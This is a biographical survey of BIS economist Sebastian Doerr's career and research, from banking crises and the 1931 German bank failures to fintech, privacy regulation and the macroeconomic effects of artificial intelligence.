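# Sebastian Doerr, economist at the Bank for International Settlements: career and research

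## Education, career and early research on banks, crises and politics

Sebastian Doerr is a senior economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. He works on financial systems and regulation in its Monetary and Economic Department, according to the BIS's *Sebastian Doerr* page. He studies how banks, funds and other lenders channel money from savers to borrowers (financial intermediation), and in particular what happens to the wider economy when this process breaks down or changes. He began with banking crises, turned to financial technology after joining the BIS in 2019, and since 2024 has written about artificial intelligence and the private credit funds that help finance it.

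Central banks own the BIS, which serves them as a bank, a forum and a research centre. According to a 2019 BIS job notice, economists in Doerr's department analyse policy questions for the major central banks and regulators and organise discussions among central bank governors. They also publish research. Some BIS publications, such as the *Annual Economic Report*, appear in the institution's own name. Working papers (full research papers released before journal publication) and BIS Bulletins (short papers on topical questions) carry their authors' names, and the views in them need not be those of the BIS, even when a newspaper credits the findings to "the BIS". Most of what follows comes from such signed work or from academic journals.

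### Education and posts

Doerr was born in 1988, according to his EconBiz library record, *Sebastian Dörr*, which uses the German spelling of his name. He took his first degree at the University of Munich and a master's in economics and finance at the Barcelona Graduate School of Economics. He then completed a doctorate at the University of Zurich in 2019, according to his IDEAS author page, *Sebastian Doerr*. During his studies, he visited the University of California, Los Angeles, and worked at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Washington. His earliest listed paper is a 2017 IMF working paper on Italian firms.

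Doerr was still a graduate student when he won the Young Economist Award, which the European Economic Association gives for outstanding papers presented at its annual congress. The association's own list, *Young Economist Award*, dates the prize to 2018, and the University of Zurich (2018) announced it in September of that year, but some biographies, including AMLD's *Sebastian Doerr*, a conference speaker's entry, give 2019. The winning paper, which he wrote alone, showed that rising property prices during the American housing boom lowered productivity within industries because capital and labour moved towards inefficient firms. A company that owns buildings can borrow more against them when their value rises, whether or not it is good at its business, and the firms that owned property in Doerr's data tended to be less productive. The paper became a BIS working paper in 2020 under the title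 *Housing booms, reallocation and productivity*. EconPapers' *Details about Sebastian Doerr*, a publication list updated in November 2026, shows no journal version.

At the BIS, Doerr worked for a time in the Innovation and the Digital Economy unit. The AMLD entry places him there in 2022, and his World Bank contributor's page, *Sebastian Doerr*, lists the same post. His present job is closer to the banking questions he started with. His personal homepage, *Sebastian Doerr*, also lists an affiliation with the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a London-based network of economists, and a second prize, the Young Innovators Award, which the BIS page links to the Vordenker Forum.

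In his later work, Doerr has often written with two BIS colleagues, Leonardo Gambacorta and Iñaki Aldasoro. Gambacorta led the Innovation and the Digital Economy unit while Doerr worked there. Aldasoro came to the BIS from a doctoral programme in Frankfurt, and the GSEFM placement list records the move under 2015/16. In May 2026, CitEc's *Sebastian Doerr*, a citation profile that draws on RePEc, listed 18 works with Gambacorta and 12 with Aldasoro over the previous five years. The number of separate studies is almost certainly smaller, because economists often release one paper in several series before a journal prints it, and the profile seems to count each release. It lists three works with the banking economist Steven Ongena, although he and Doerr have only one joint study, on ageing populations and bank risk-taking.

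The profile's total of 440 citations should also be adjusted downward. RePEc's lists attribute to Doerr a 2020 paper on a German airport and tourism that Luisa Doerr, not Sebastian, co-wrote. EconPapers shows 20 citations for it.

### Separating a bank's troubles from its customers'

Much of Doerr's early research deals with one problem of cause and effect. When a bank lends less and the firms that borrow from it shrink, the bank may have run short of money and left the firms without enough credit, or the firms may have had fewer orders and wanted less credit. Either would produce the same decline in the data.

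Economists get round this by looking for a shock that hits some banks harder than others for reasons that have little to do with the customers under study. They then compare customers who happened to depend on the stricken banks with customers who did not. In its simplest form the comparison is a regression:

change in outcome = α + β × exposure + γ × controls + error

The outcome might be a firm's investment or a town's income. Exposure measures how much the firm or town relied on the affected banks before the shock, and the controls are other features, such as size or industry, that could affect the outcome independently. The coefficient of interest, β, is the extra change in the outcome associated with more exposure. It measures a causal effect only if exposed and unexposed firms would have changed alike without the shock. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so the credibility of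 such papers depends on indirect evidence for it.

*Credit-supply shocks and firm productivity in Italy*, which Doerr wrote with Mehdi Raissi and Anke Weber and published in the *Journal of International Money and Finance* in 2018, examines the link between bank lending and productivity. Italy had both weak banks and poor productivity growth, and it was hard to tell which was causing the other. Doerr and his co-authors therefore used banks' losses on foreign loans to identify shocks to credit supply. Some Italian banks had lent more than others to foreign borrowers who later fell into distress. Losses on those loans had no obvious link to the prospects of the same banks' customers in Italy, so a cut in lending that followed them probably originated with the bank rather than its customers.

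Firms that depended on the harder-hit banks saw slower loan growth and invested less, and they ended up with less capital per worker and lower productivity. The paper attributes much of the productivity loss to rigid labour markets. A firm that loses credit would like to adjust its workforce and equipment together, but if it cannot readily change the number or mix of its workers, it is left with a combination it would not have chosen. The damage was greater in firms that used a lot of capital or relied heavily on outside finance, as one would expect if credit was the cause. The data covered syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one company. These loans go mostly to larger firms, so the estimates are less informative about the small family businesses that make up much of the Italian economy.

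### The German banking crisis of 1931

The best-known of these studies, *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization: How Failing Banks Paved Hitler's Path to Power*, applies the same reasoning to votes. Doerr wrote it with Stefan Gissler, José-Luis Peydró and Hans-Joachim Voth. It appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, four years after it was first released as a discussion paper.

In the summer of 1931 Germany was deep in the Depression, and its banks relied heavily on short-term money from abroad. Nordwolle, a large textile company, then collapsed after hiding huge losses. One of its main lenders, the Darmstädter und Nationalbank (Danatbank), was among the country's biggest banks and closed on 13 July. Savers rushed to withdraw money from other banks, the government shut the banking system for several days, and Dresdner Bank, another large Berlin bank, also needed rescue. The Nazi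 party's share of the vote rose from 18 per cent in September 1930 to 37 per cent in July 1932.

That sequence suggests a connection but cannot establish one, since unemployment was rising and governments were falling over the same months. Doerr and his co-authors therefore compared cities. They collected data on where the banks had branches and which banks firms used before the crisis, and used these to measure how much each city depended on Danatbank. They then examined whether trends changed after its failure in the cities that had relied on it more.

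Companies tied to the failing banks lost credit and cut their wage bills, and incomes fell more in the cities where such companies were concentrated. Nazi support also grew more between the elections before and after the crisis in cities that were more exposed to Danatbank.

Lost income is only part of the explanation. Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda held him up as proof that Jewish financiers had ruined the country. Dresdner Bank did not give propagandists the same target. Doerr and his co-authors found that both failures did serious economic damage, but only exposure to Danatbank strongly predicted Nazi voting. If hardship alone had moved voters, the two failures should have had similar effects on voting. The difference suggests that it also mattered whom people could be persuaded to blame.

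The effect of Danatbank's failure on the Nazi vote was also larger in cities with a history of antisemitism. Voth and Nico Voigtländer had earlier traced such local histories as far back as the pogroms of the fourteenth century. After 1933, attacks on Jews and deportations were also more frequent in places the banking crisis had hit. The authors interpret this to mean that financial distress radicalised voters most where it could activate existing prejudice.

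Danatbank's cities may have differed from others even before the bank failed. An aggressive bank might have gathered weaker customers, or grown in places that were already drifting towards the Nazis. Doerr and his co-authors address this partly by showing that exposed cities had no comparable swing to the Nazis before the failure, and partly by controlling for local economic and social conditions. The failure also stemmed from hidden losses at one textile company, which had little to do with politics in the many other cities where Danatbank did business. An explanation based only on local economic weakness would also have to account for why that weakness showed up in votes in cities exposed to Danatbank but not in those exposed to Dresdner, which failed too.

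This is good evidence that the bank failure shifted votes, but much weaker evidence of how many of the votes that brought Hitler to power came from it. The method measures differences between cities, and the Nazis also gained enormously in cities with little exposure. Other causes were at work in the same years. Gregori Galofré-Vilà, Christopher Meissner and colleagues (2021), in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, found larger Nazi gains in areas where the effects of the government's spending cuts and tax rises were more severe. The two findings are compatible, but the subtitle "How Failing Banks Paved Hitler's Path to Power" makes a stronger claim than either would support alone.

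### Banks that keep lending, and banks that regulators test

Doerr and Philipp Schaz studied which banks keep their lending steady during crises in *Geographic diversification and bank lending during crises*, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2021. With 50 citations, it is the most cited of his journal articles on the EconPapers list.

They again used syndicated loans, this time from many countries, and looked at what lenders did when a banking crisis struck the borrower's country. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to the same company at the same time, so a researcher can compare the banks while holding the company fixed. The company's sales, prospects and demand for credit are the same for every lender, so a difference in lending must come from the banks or from their particular relationships with the company.

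Banks whose loans were spread across more countries kept up their lending better. Doerr and Schaz attribute this to funding, because a bank with business in many places can still raise new money when one of its markets is in trouble. Borrowers benefited too, as firms with more diversified lenders did better on investment and employment. Earlier research had concentrated on whether a lender was foreign or domestic, and often portrayed foreign banks as the ones that withdraw. The result implies that this distinction is too coarse, because diversified foreign banks behave differently from less diversified ones. However, banks do not diversify at random, and diversified banks may also be better run. Doerr returned to the subject of funding in 2024 with a paper of his own, *Bank Geographic Diversification and Funding Stability*.

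*Stress Tests, Entrepreneurship, and Innovation* (*Review of Finance*, 2021) studies a shock that came from regulators. After the 2008 financial crisis, US authorities began to test whether large banks had enough capital to survive a severe recession. The test scenarios include a steep fall in house prices, which makes loans secured by homes look risky. Many Americans use such loans to start a business.

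Doerr found that the tested banks took fewer risks, as the regulators intended, but also cut small business loans secured by home equity. In counties where tested banks had a larger presence before the tests, entrepreneurship recovered more slowly and young firms applied for fewer patents.

Counties with many large banks differ from other counties in many ways, and some had suffered badly in the housing crash. These differences might explain the result, a doubt that also applies to the German comparison. Doerr therefore also compared industries. The decline was steeper in industries whose young firms rely more on home equity, which a generally weak county economy would not readily explain. The estimates do not establish the total effect nationwide, because some founders may have borrowed from untested banks or set up elsewhere, in which case part of the measured gap is business that moved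 rather than disappeared. The estimates also leave out the value of avoiding any crises that safer banks may have prevented, so the paper identifies a drawback of stress tests without showing that the tests were a mistake.

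## Fintech, big tech and personal data, 2019 to 2023

The founders in Doerr's stress-test study borrowed against their homes, and credit became scarcer when banks grew wary of such loans. Fintech lenders promise to ease this problem by judging borrowers partly from data, such as records of rent, utility bills or online activity. They may therefore be able to lend to people who own little and have a short credit history. During his first years at the BIS, Doerr and his co-authors studied how well fintech fulfils this and similar promises, looking at who uses the new services, who funds the companies behind them, and what happens to the data customers hand over.

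### Who uses fintech

Women have less access to banks than men in much of the world, and policymakers hoped that cheap digital services would narrow the gap. Chen, Doerr and colleagues (2021), in *The fintech gender gap*, found that fintech had not done so. They used the consultancy EY's online survey of 27,103 adults in 28 countries, carried out in early 2019. About 29 per cent of men had used a fintech company's product in the previous six months, against 21 per cent of women. Men used fintech more in every country surveyed except India and Peru, where use was about equal. The worldwide gap in bank account ownership is similar in percentage points (72 per cent of men and 65 per cent of women have an account), but because far fewer people use fintech, the fintech gap is about three times as large relative to average use.

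Men and women in the survey also differed in income, education and employment, so the authors added controls step by step to see how much of the gap remained.

| Control added | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Age, income, education and other personal characteristics | 5.9 |
| Country | 5.2 |
| Worry about security online | almost unchanged |
| Willingness to use new financial technology | 3.1 |
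| Willingness to use fintechs for a lower price | 2.3 |
| Willingness to use fintechs for better-suited products | 2.2 |

Product suitability seems to contribute almost nothing only because it comes last in the order and overlaps with the attitudes before it. The 2021 version treated it as unimportant. In a revision, Chen, Doerr and colleagues (2022) used a method that does not depend on the order, and found that attitudes accounted for 80 per cent of the explained part of the gap. Willingness to use new technology made up almost half of that contribution, while price and suitability each made up a little over a quarter. The *Journal of Financial Intermediation* published the study in 2023.

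These attitudes are close to the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Someone who would not consider a digital bank is unlikely to have used one, and people may become comfortable with a technology by using it. The result therefore shows more about where the gap lies than about why it exists.

The role of privacy in the gap is unclear. Women worried slightly more than men about security when dealing with companies online, but controlling for this barely changed the gap. However, the price measure also reflects whether people would share personal data for a cheaper offer, which men were more willing to do, so reluctance to make that trade may still matter.

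The gap was no smaller when a traditional bank supplied the new product, which suggests it will not close simply because banks move their services online. The main limitation is that everyone in the sample was already online and willing to answer surveys for payment. The authors argue that a survey of the whole population would probably show a wider gap, because more women than men are offline. They also had no direct measure of how willing people were to take risks.

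### Why new users bought crypto

*Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (2022), by Auer, Cornelli, Doerr and two co-authors, is another study of new users and centres on risk-taking. The team collected data on more than 200 apps for trading cryptocurrencies in 95 countries between August 2015 and June 2022. Nearly 40 per cent of users were men under 35. The researchers tested whether people buy Bitcoin as a refuge from unreliable banks and governments, as enthusiasts often describe it, or simply because its price has been rising.

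The price mattered more than any other factor they examined. When it rose by 1 per cent, the number of daily users rose by about 1.1 per cent, or 0.9 per cent after controls for share prices, gold, inflation and economic uncertainty. User numbers tended to follow the price after about two months, and young men reacted most strongly. Distrust of institutions may still play some part, since the link between price and use was weaker in countries with better regulation and less corruption.

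New buyers can also push the price up, so the authors looked for price falls that users had not caused. In May 2021 China cracked down on Bitcoin mining, the computing that processes transactions, and the price fell by 39 per cent. In January 2022 unrest in Kazakhstan, where many miners had moved, disrupted mining again and the price fell by almost 20 per cent. The inflow of users slowed by 30 per cent outside China after the first shock and by 15 per cent outside Kazakhstan after the second.

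This supports a causal effect of prices on the number of users, although news of a Chinese crackdown could also have discouraged buyers directly. In a separate statistical model, prices and user numbers affected each other, but the effect of users on prices was shorter-lived. The main estimates use the number of people who open an app on a given day, so they may reflect existing users checking their apps more often when prices rise.

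Most of these users probably bought at a bad time. About 73 per cent had first downloaded an app when Bitcoin cost more than $20,000, which was above its price in October 2022. If every user had bought $100 of Bitcoin in the month of the download and each month afterwards, 81 per cent would have lost money, and the median user would have lost $431 of the $900 invested. The largest holders tended to sell when prices rose, while small holders bought.

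The losses are simulated because the data contain no individual trades, and their size depends heavily on the date used to measure them. Bitcoin passed $100,000 in December 2024, so people who held it until then would have done much better. The *IMF Economic Review* published the study in 2026, according to EconPapers.

### Who funds new financial firms

Young fintech companies need money before they have much to show investors, who may not know whether regulators will allow the product. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first "regulatory sandbox", a scheme to reduce this uncertainty. Selected firms test a product on a limited number of customers for six months under supervision, and a case officer guides them through the rules. Around 50 countries have since set up their own sandboxes.

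Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, examined whether entering the sandbox run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) helped firms raise capital. Firms entered in five batches between 2016 and 2019, which allowed the researchers to compare firms that had just entered with firms that the FCA accepted later. They compared only accepted firms because the FCA chooses firms with promising innovations, which investors might have backed anyway.

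The 56 firms in this comparison raised about 15 per cent more after entering the sandbox, or roughly $700,000 on an average deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 6 per cent. Matching sandbox firms with 158 outsiders of similar age, industry and location produced an almost identical estimate.

The 15 per cent figure depends partly on the unit in which money is measured, because the authors added one to every amount before taking logarithms. They did this because most firms raise nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm. They reached similar conclusions with methods that treat zeros differently, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

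Entering the sandbox seems to have helped firms partly by signalling their quality to investors. Small and young firms, which investors know least about, gained the most, and first-time and foreign investors became more common. The case officers probably helped too, since firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), the journal version, also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

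Comparing earlier with later batches does not entirely remove selection bias. A firm may apply just when it is ready to expand, and would then have raised more money even without the sandbox. The paper reports no unusual rise in funding before entry, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a different conclusion. They found that sandbox firms did better than similar outsiders, but not significantly better than they had before taking part. This suggests that the FCA picked stronger companies and did little to improve their performance. However, the funding comparison included only 38 sandbox firms and 38 matched outsiders, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

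Hellmann and his co-authors also found that when one firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry and other start-ups there raised more money. If the sandbox helps firms outside it, the comparison firms in the study by Cornelli and colleagues may also have benefited, which would make the 15 per cent estimate too low. The direct benefit to participants remains in dispute. Neither study compares accepted firms with applicants that the FCA narrowly rejected, which would be a better test.

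### How privacy rights can help a data-hungry lender

In a survey of US households, 70 per cent had high trust in traditional financial institutions to handle their data, but only 30 per cent had high trust in fintechs. In *Privacy regulation and fintech lending*, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues (2023) argued that a privacy law could help even the lenders that use the most data, if it made people more comfortable about sharing.

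They studied the California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in January 2020. It gives Californians the right to know what data a company holds about them, to have the data deleted and to forbid their sale, but it does not generally stop companies from collecting them. The authors used about 900,000 mortgage applications from 2018 to 2021, all from counties along California's borders with Arizona, Nevada and Oregon. In simplified form, they calculated:

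effect = (change at fintechs − change at banks, in California) − (change at fintechs − change at banks, across the border)

Subtracting the change at banks removes whatever affected all Californian lenders, such as a local housing boom, and subtracting the change in neighbouring states removes whatever helped fintechs on both sides of the border.

Applications to fintechs rose by 14.6 per cent relative to banks. Fintechs' interest rates fell by 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) relative to banks, although higher demand would normally let a lender charge more. The authors attribute the lower rates to better information. Applicants who feel protected share more data, so the lender can tell good risks from bad more accurately, turn away more of the weak applicants and charge the others less.

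Several results fit this explanation. Fintechs rejected a larger share of applications than banks did, varied their rates more between borrowers and made more use of non-standard credit scores. The fall in rates reached 12 basis points in areas with many minority residents, whose credit risk standard scores often measure poorly. It was larger still, between 16 and 22 basis points, for loans that lenders did not sell to the government-backed housing agencies. Lenders have more reason to screen these borrowers and more freedom to choose which data they use. A later version in *Management Science*, *Privacy Regulation and Fintech Lending*, adds that default rates fell by more at fintechs than at other lenders, which is stronger evidence of better screening because it measures loan outcomes.

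Covid-19 arrived within weeks of the law and may have driven people from bank branches to online lenders. The effect remained after controlling for local infections and movement, and a simple surge in demand would not explain lower interest rates. The lack of credit scores in the public mortgage data is a harder problem. Doerr and his co-authors had to rely on income and debt ratios to check whether safer borrowers had moved to fintechs, and they could not see what data applicants shared. They also had only two years of data from before the law, which is limited evidence that fintechs in California were not already on a different path.

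The June 2023 version of *Privacy regulation and fintech lending* reported the effect as a 19 per cent increase in fintechs' market share, while the August version gives an increase of 2.2 percentage points, or 13 per cent of the average share.

A privacy rule can also have the opposite effect on lending if it prevents lenders from obtaining customers' data. In India, a change in Google's policy ended a fintech lender's access to data on its Android customers' phones. Applications from Android users rose by about 26 per cent, according to UCLA Anderson Review, so borrowers there seem to have valued privacy too. But the lender's approval rate for these applications fell by 16 to 18 percentage points. The Californian law, by contrast, still let customers share their data with a lender they trusted.

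### Big techs and data in place of collateral

In *Big techs in finance* (2023), Doerr, Frost and colleagues reviewed the research and policy debate on large technology companies that offer financial services and also run platforms where people shop, talk or sell. Their account centres on a loop between data, networks and activities. A company collects data on what its users do and uses it to improve its services, which attracts more users. Each new user makes the platform more valuable to the others (a network effect), since sellers want to be where the buyers are. A larger network makes it worthwhile to add activities such as payments and loans, which produce more data.

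The same data can reduce the need for collateral. A bank asks a small firm for property partly because it cannot easily see how the business is doing, and partly because it wants something to seize if the firm does not repay. A platform that handles a merchant's sales already has much of that information. *Big Techs vs Banks* (2022), another BIS working paper, explains that the platform also has a way to enforce repayment, because a merchant that defaults can lose access to the platform as well as to future loans.

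If a merchant cannot easily sell elsewhere, the platform can use its data to take most of the merchant's profit. Doerr and colleagues accept that big techs can make finance more efficient and reach people whom banks neglect, but they warn that these companies can also dominate markets quickly, discriminate between customers and harm privacy. Regulators must therefore balance competition, privacy and financial stability, which can conflict. For example, requiring a platform to share its data with rivals could weaken its hold on merchants but would also give more companies access to personal information.

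Giving customers the choice, as California did, avoids some of this conflict, but not everyone will make the same choice. *Nothing to Hide?*, which Doerr wrote with Olivier Armantier, Jon Frost, Andreas Fuster and Kelly Shue, examines gender and age differences in willingness to share data. IDEAS/RePEc lists a 2024 version, and the CEPR released the paper in 2025. If women or older people share less, lenders know less about them and may offer them worse terms, even when the law treats everyone alike. A model trained mostly on people who share freely may also be less accurate for those who do not.

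Small firms can be left out in a similar way, because many have little data to share. Doerr examined their access to credit in a 2025 BIS Bulletin, *How far can digital innovation improve credit to small firms in emerging market economies?* In *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments*, Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng (2026) found that small businesses in India with more digital payments were more likely to get a loan from a fintech, paid lower rates and defaulted less, even after controls for ordinary credit scores. They compare payment records to "digital collateral", which a shop that deals only in cash lacks.

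A loan's safety also depends on the lender's ability to collect, not only on its information about the borrower. The Indian lender that lost access to phone data had used them both to judge applications and to reach borrowers' friends and relatives when payments were late. Its approvals may therefore have fallen partly because it was less able to press borrowers to repay, a problem that better credit scoring would not fix.

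## Artificial intelligence, the economy and central banks, from 2024

For years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, banks and fintech lenders had used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data to make predictions. ChatGPT is generative AI, which produces text, images or music from instructions in ordinary language. Households and firms adopted it quickly, and Doerr's research widened from how data change lending to how AI might change output, prices and jobs across the economy.

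His main study of the subject is *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, a BIS working paper of April 2024 written with Aldasoro, Gambacorta and Daniel Rees. The paper measures how exposed each US industry is to AI and uses the results in a model of the whole economy. In the model, AI raises output, consumption and investment in the short and long run. Inflation may rise or fall at first, depending on whether people expect the gains.

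### An index of exposure to AI

The index builds on a measure that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. They took ten AI applications, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 abilities that people use at work, such as memorising or lifting. Survey respondents judged whether each application was of use for each ability, which gave every pair a score from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (closely related). The rest is addition and averaging:

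- exposure of an ability = sum of its scores for the ten applications, from 0 to 10
- exposure of an occupation = average over the 52 abilities, weighted by how much the occupation relies on each
- exposure of an industry = average over its occupations, weighted by their shares of the industry's workforce

For example, an ability that scored 0.5 with all ten applications would have an exposure of 5. That exposure would get more weight in occupations that rely heavily on the ability, and those occupations would get more weight in industries that employ many people in them.

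Finance, insurance and the management of companies ranked near the top. Agriculture and transport ranked last because much of their work is physical. The differences are small, however. In *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026) plotted the same kind of measure for 16 groups of US industries, and all scored between about 5 and 6.4. The averages are close together because most industries employ accountants, managers and clerks as well as manual workers.

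### From productivity to output

The model contains households, a government, a central bank and many industries that buy from one another. The authors took the size of these purchases from US input-output tables. They then raised total factor productivity (TFP), or output relative to the labour and capital used. They gave larger gains to industries more exposed to AI, and scaled the gains to add up to a chosen figure for the whole economy.

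Each gain spreads through prices. If AI lets an insurer handle claims with less work, the insurer can charge less. A furniture maker that buys insurance then has lower costs, even if it does not use AI, and can lower its own prices. Higher incomes also increase demand for furniture, which gives the furniture maker a reason to invest in more machines.

The economy-wide figure was 1.5 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year for a decade, and GDP ended up about 35 per cent higher in the long run. Both numbers appear in Elfsbacka-Schmöller (2024), in *Discussion*, a set of comments that Michaela Elfsbacka-Schmöller, an economist at the European Central Bank and the Bank of Finland, gave on the paper at a conference in Madrid. Compounded over ten years, the productivity gain alone is much smaller:

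1.015¹⁰ ≈ 1.16, or 16 per cent

Much of the difference comes from investment. When capital becomes more productive, firms buy more of it, which raises output further. In a textbook economy with one industry, where capital earns a third of income and grows in line with output in the long run, a 16 per cent rise in TFP raises output by about 25 per cent (1.16 to the power of 1.5). Links between industries can account for most of the rest, since each firm benefits from its suppliers' gains as well as its own. Capital takes many years to accumulate, so the 35 per cent is not a forecast for the end of the first decade.

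### Why inflation depends on expectations

In the model, AI raises supply gradually as productivity improves. Demand can move sooner because households and firms base their spending partly on the income they expect.

If nobody foresees the gains, firms can produce more at lower cost, but households spend only a little more because they do not know that their incomes will keep rising. Supply grows faster than demand, so inflation falls and the central bank cuts interest rates. Later, as incomes grow, consumption and investment catch up. Inflation then rises moderately, and the central bank raises rates above their initial level.

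If everyone foresees the gains, households feel richer and start to spend income that AI has not yet generated. Demand exceeds supply, so inflation rises immediately. The extra consumption also takes resources away from investment, which slows output growth at first, but the economy eventually ends up in the same place as it would if the gains were unforeseen.

The BIS's *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024), a chapter of that year's *Annual Economic Report*, drew on the study and judged the first path more likely because earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, had lowered inflation at first. A February 2024 survey of US households offers some support for this view. On average, men saw a 26 per cent chance that AI would make them more productive at work, and women a 19 per cent chance, so few households seem to have been planning for a large rise in income. Firms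 and investors may have been more optimistic.

Later evidence points the other way. Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, estimated that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation between 2007 and 2025, and that the effect had grown in recent years. The estimate relies on an index that includes AI investment and data-centre activity as well as patents, so it may largely reflect the cost of building AI, which comes before most of the productivity gains. In April 2026, Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026) described central banks as divided over whether AI would first raise or lower prices.

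### Which industries gain

Output rises in every industry in the model, but an industry's own exposure to AI poorly predicts how much it grows in the long run. One reason is that exposure scores vary far less across industries than what they buy, what they sell and how much labour they need. Output rises less in labour-intensive industries, which benefit less from capital accumulation. The industries whose output grows most also have the largest falls in prices and hours worked, so some of their workers move elsewhere.

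Aldasoro and colleagues also simulated an AI that improves only one sector. For the same increase in aggregate productivity, output grew twice as much when AI improved industries that make consumption goods as when it improved industries that make investment goods. They attribute this to the links between sectors. The result is not obvious, since cheaper machines should help every industry expand, and it may depend on how the model represents those links. They conclude that economists should pay more attention to who uses an industry's output and less to whether the industry relies mainly on labour or capital.

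### Objections to the model

Elfsbacka-Schmöller called the 1.5-point productivity gain an ad hoc assumption, taken from other studies that disagreed widely. It was also at the upper end of the range in the BIS chapter, which cites estimates of 0.5 to 1.5 points and a lower one by the economist Daron Acemoglu. These estimates are for labour productivity, or output per worker, which rises partly because firms give workers more equipment. The model adds that effect separately, so a 1.5-point gain in TFP is more optimistic than the same gain in labour productivity.

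More recent estimates are lower. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues compared six estimates of AI's effect on annual TFP growth in *AI and the global economy*, a 2026 BIS Bulletin that Doerr did not co-write. They found a median of 0.48 percentage points, with Acemoglu's estimate at 0.07 and most of the others between 0.3 and 0.9. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Filippucci, Gal and Schief projected a gain of up to 0.9 points a year for the United States.

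With an extra 0.5 points of growth a year, TFP would be about 5 per cent higher after a decade instead of 16 per cent. If GDP responded in the same proportion as in the 2024 model, it would rise by about 11 per cent in the long run instead of 35 per cent. Gambacorta and Rees themselves used the lower figure in a newer simulation with other colleagues. However, five of the six estimates date from 2025 or earlier, so they mostly rest on evidence about AI that is less capable than what firms can use now. A smaller productivity gain would also reduce the effects on inflation, but would not necessarily change their direction.

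The model treats every exposure score as a productivity gain, but a high score may mean either that AI makes a worker more productive or that it makes the worker unnecessary. Elfsbacka-Schmöller pointed out that if many people lost their jobs, wages and spending could fall. Inflation might then stay too low, and central banks would have to push it up towards their targets, whereas in the model they raise interest rates to restrain it.

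The authors' second extra simulation is only indirectly relevant to this. It had AI raise the productivity of labour alone or of capital alone, and the results barely changed. But a technology that doubles what each worker can do still needs workers, so the simulation does not cover a technology that replaces them. The authors had already presented both simulations at the Madrid conference, and Aldasoro and colleagues presented the same two the following month.

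Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) had discussed job losses more directly in *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, a July policy brief written with Gaston Gelos, the deputy head of their department. They explained that displaced workers may lack the skills for new jobs and that some may never find work again. Either would reduce consumption and prolong the period of low inflation, though the brief contains no simulation of mass unemployment. They also defended the neutral exposure index, arguing that researchers who decide in advance which occupations AI will replace risk assuming their conclusion. That is a fair defence of the index, but not of the model, which assumes that exposure always helps.

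In the simulations, AI raises productivity growth for ten years, after which output stays higher but grows no faster than before. Elfsbacka-Schmöller objected that a true general-purpose technology keeps improving and leads to further inventions, which would raise growth permanently. The natural rate of interest, at which the economy runs at capacity with stable inflation, would then rise, and central banks would have to set higher rates in normal times. The policy brief mentions innovation as a source of future productivity but does not analyse its effect on interest rates.

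### Who uses generative AI, and whom they trust

The February 2024 survey that recorded households' expectations also covered their use of AI. Doerr and his co-authors added questions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations, and 890 of the 1,024 household heads who received them responded. In *The gen AI gender gap*, Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues (2024) found that 50 per cent of men and 37 per cent of women had used generative AI in the previous 12 months. Nineteen per cent of men and 12 per cent of women used it at least weekly. *Economics Letters* published the study later that year.

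The authors tested several explanations, much as Doerr and others had done for the fintech gender gap. Controlling for age, income, education and other personal characteristics reduced the gap only from 12.5 to 10.4 percentage points. Adding attitudes to privacy and trust reduced it to 7.5 points, and adding expected economic benefits and risks instead reduced it to 8.4. Adding only how much respondents thought they knew about generative AI reduced it to just 0.5 points. A calculation that does not depend on the order of the controls attributed about three-quarters of the explained gap to knowledge and split the rest about equally between the other two groups of attitudes.

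The authors caution that this does not establish cause, since people may learn about AI by using it, as with fintech. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, so some of the difference may be in confidence rather than knowledge. A course on AI might therefore narrow the gap by much less than three-quarters.

The explanation based on attitudes also needs some care. The paper describes men as less concerned about privacy, but men and women gave almost identical answers on the risks of data breaches and abuse. It also describes men as seeing lower risks from AI, yet men estimated an 11 per cent chance of losing their job to AI, compared with 8 per cent for women. Men and women differed most clearly in how much they trusted AI compared with a human. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first five rows, a score below 4 means less trust in AI than in a human service.

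| Trust | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI in education and training | 3.93 | 3.43 |
| AI in providing information | 3.73 | 3.29 |
| AI in medicine | 3.09 | 2.45 |
| AI in banking | 3.02 | 2.60 |
| AI in public policy | 2.70 | 2.40 |
| Banks to keep data safe when using AI | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| Government to keep data safe when using AI | 2.95 | 2.90 |
| Fintechs to keep data safe when using AI | 2.82 | 2.65 |
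| Big techs to keep data safe when using AI | 2.37 | 2.26 |

Both men and women trusted AI less than humans in every area, and respondents trusted big techs least with their data, even though these companies supply many of the leading AI tools. Doerr and Aldasoro discussed consumers' expectations and the wider economic effects of AI in a BIS podcast in May 2024.

Equal access may not be enough to close the gender gap. Harvard researchers gave some 17,000 Kenyan entrepreneurs free access to ChatGPT and instructions for using it, but women were still about 13 per cent less likely than men to take it up, according to Emerging Europe's *Mind the AI gender gap*. In the US survey, women were 26 per cent less likely than men to have used generative AI. The two groups are too different to compare closely, and the Kenyan result cannot show whether the American gap has narrowed since early 2024.

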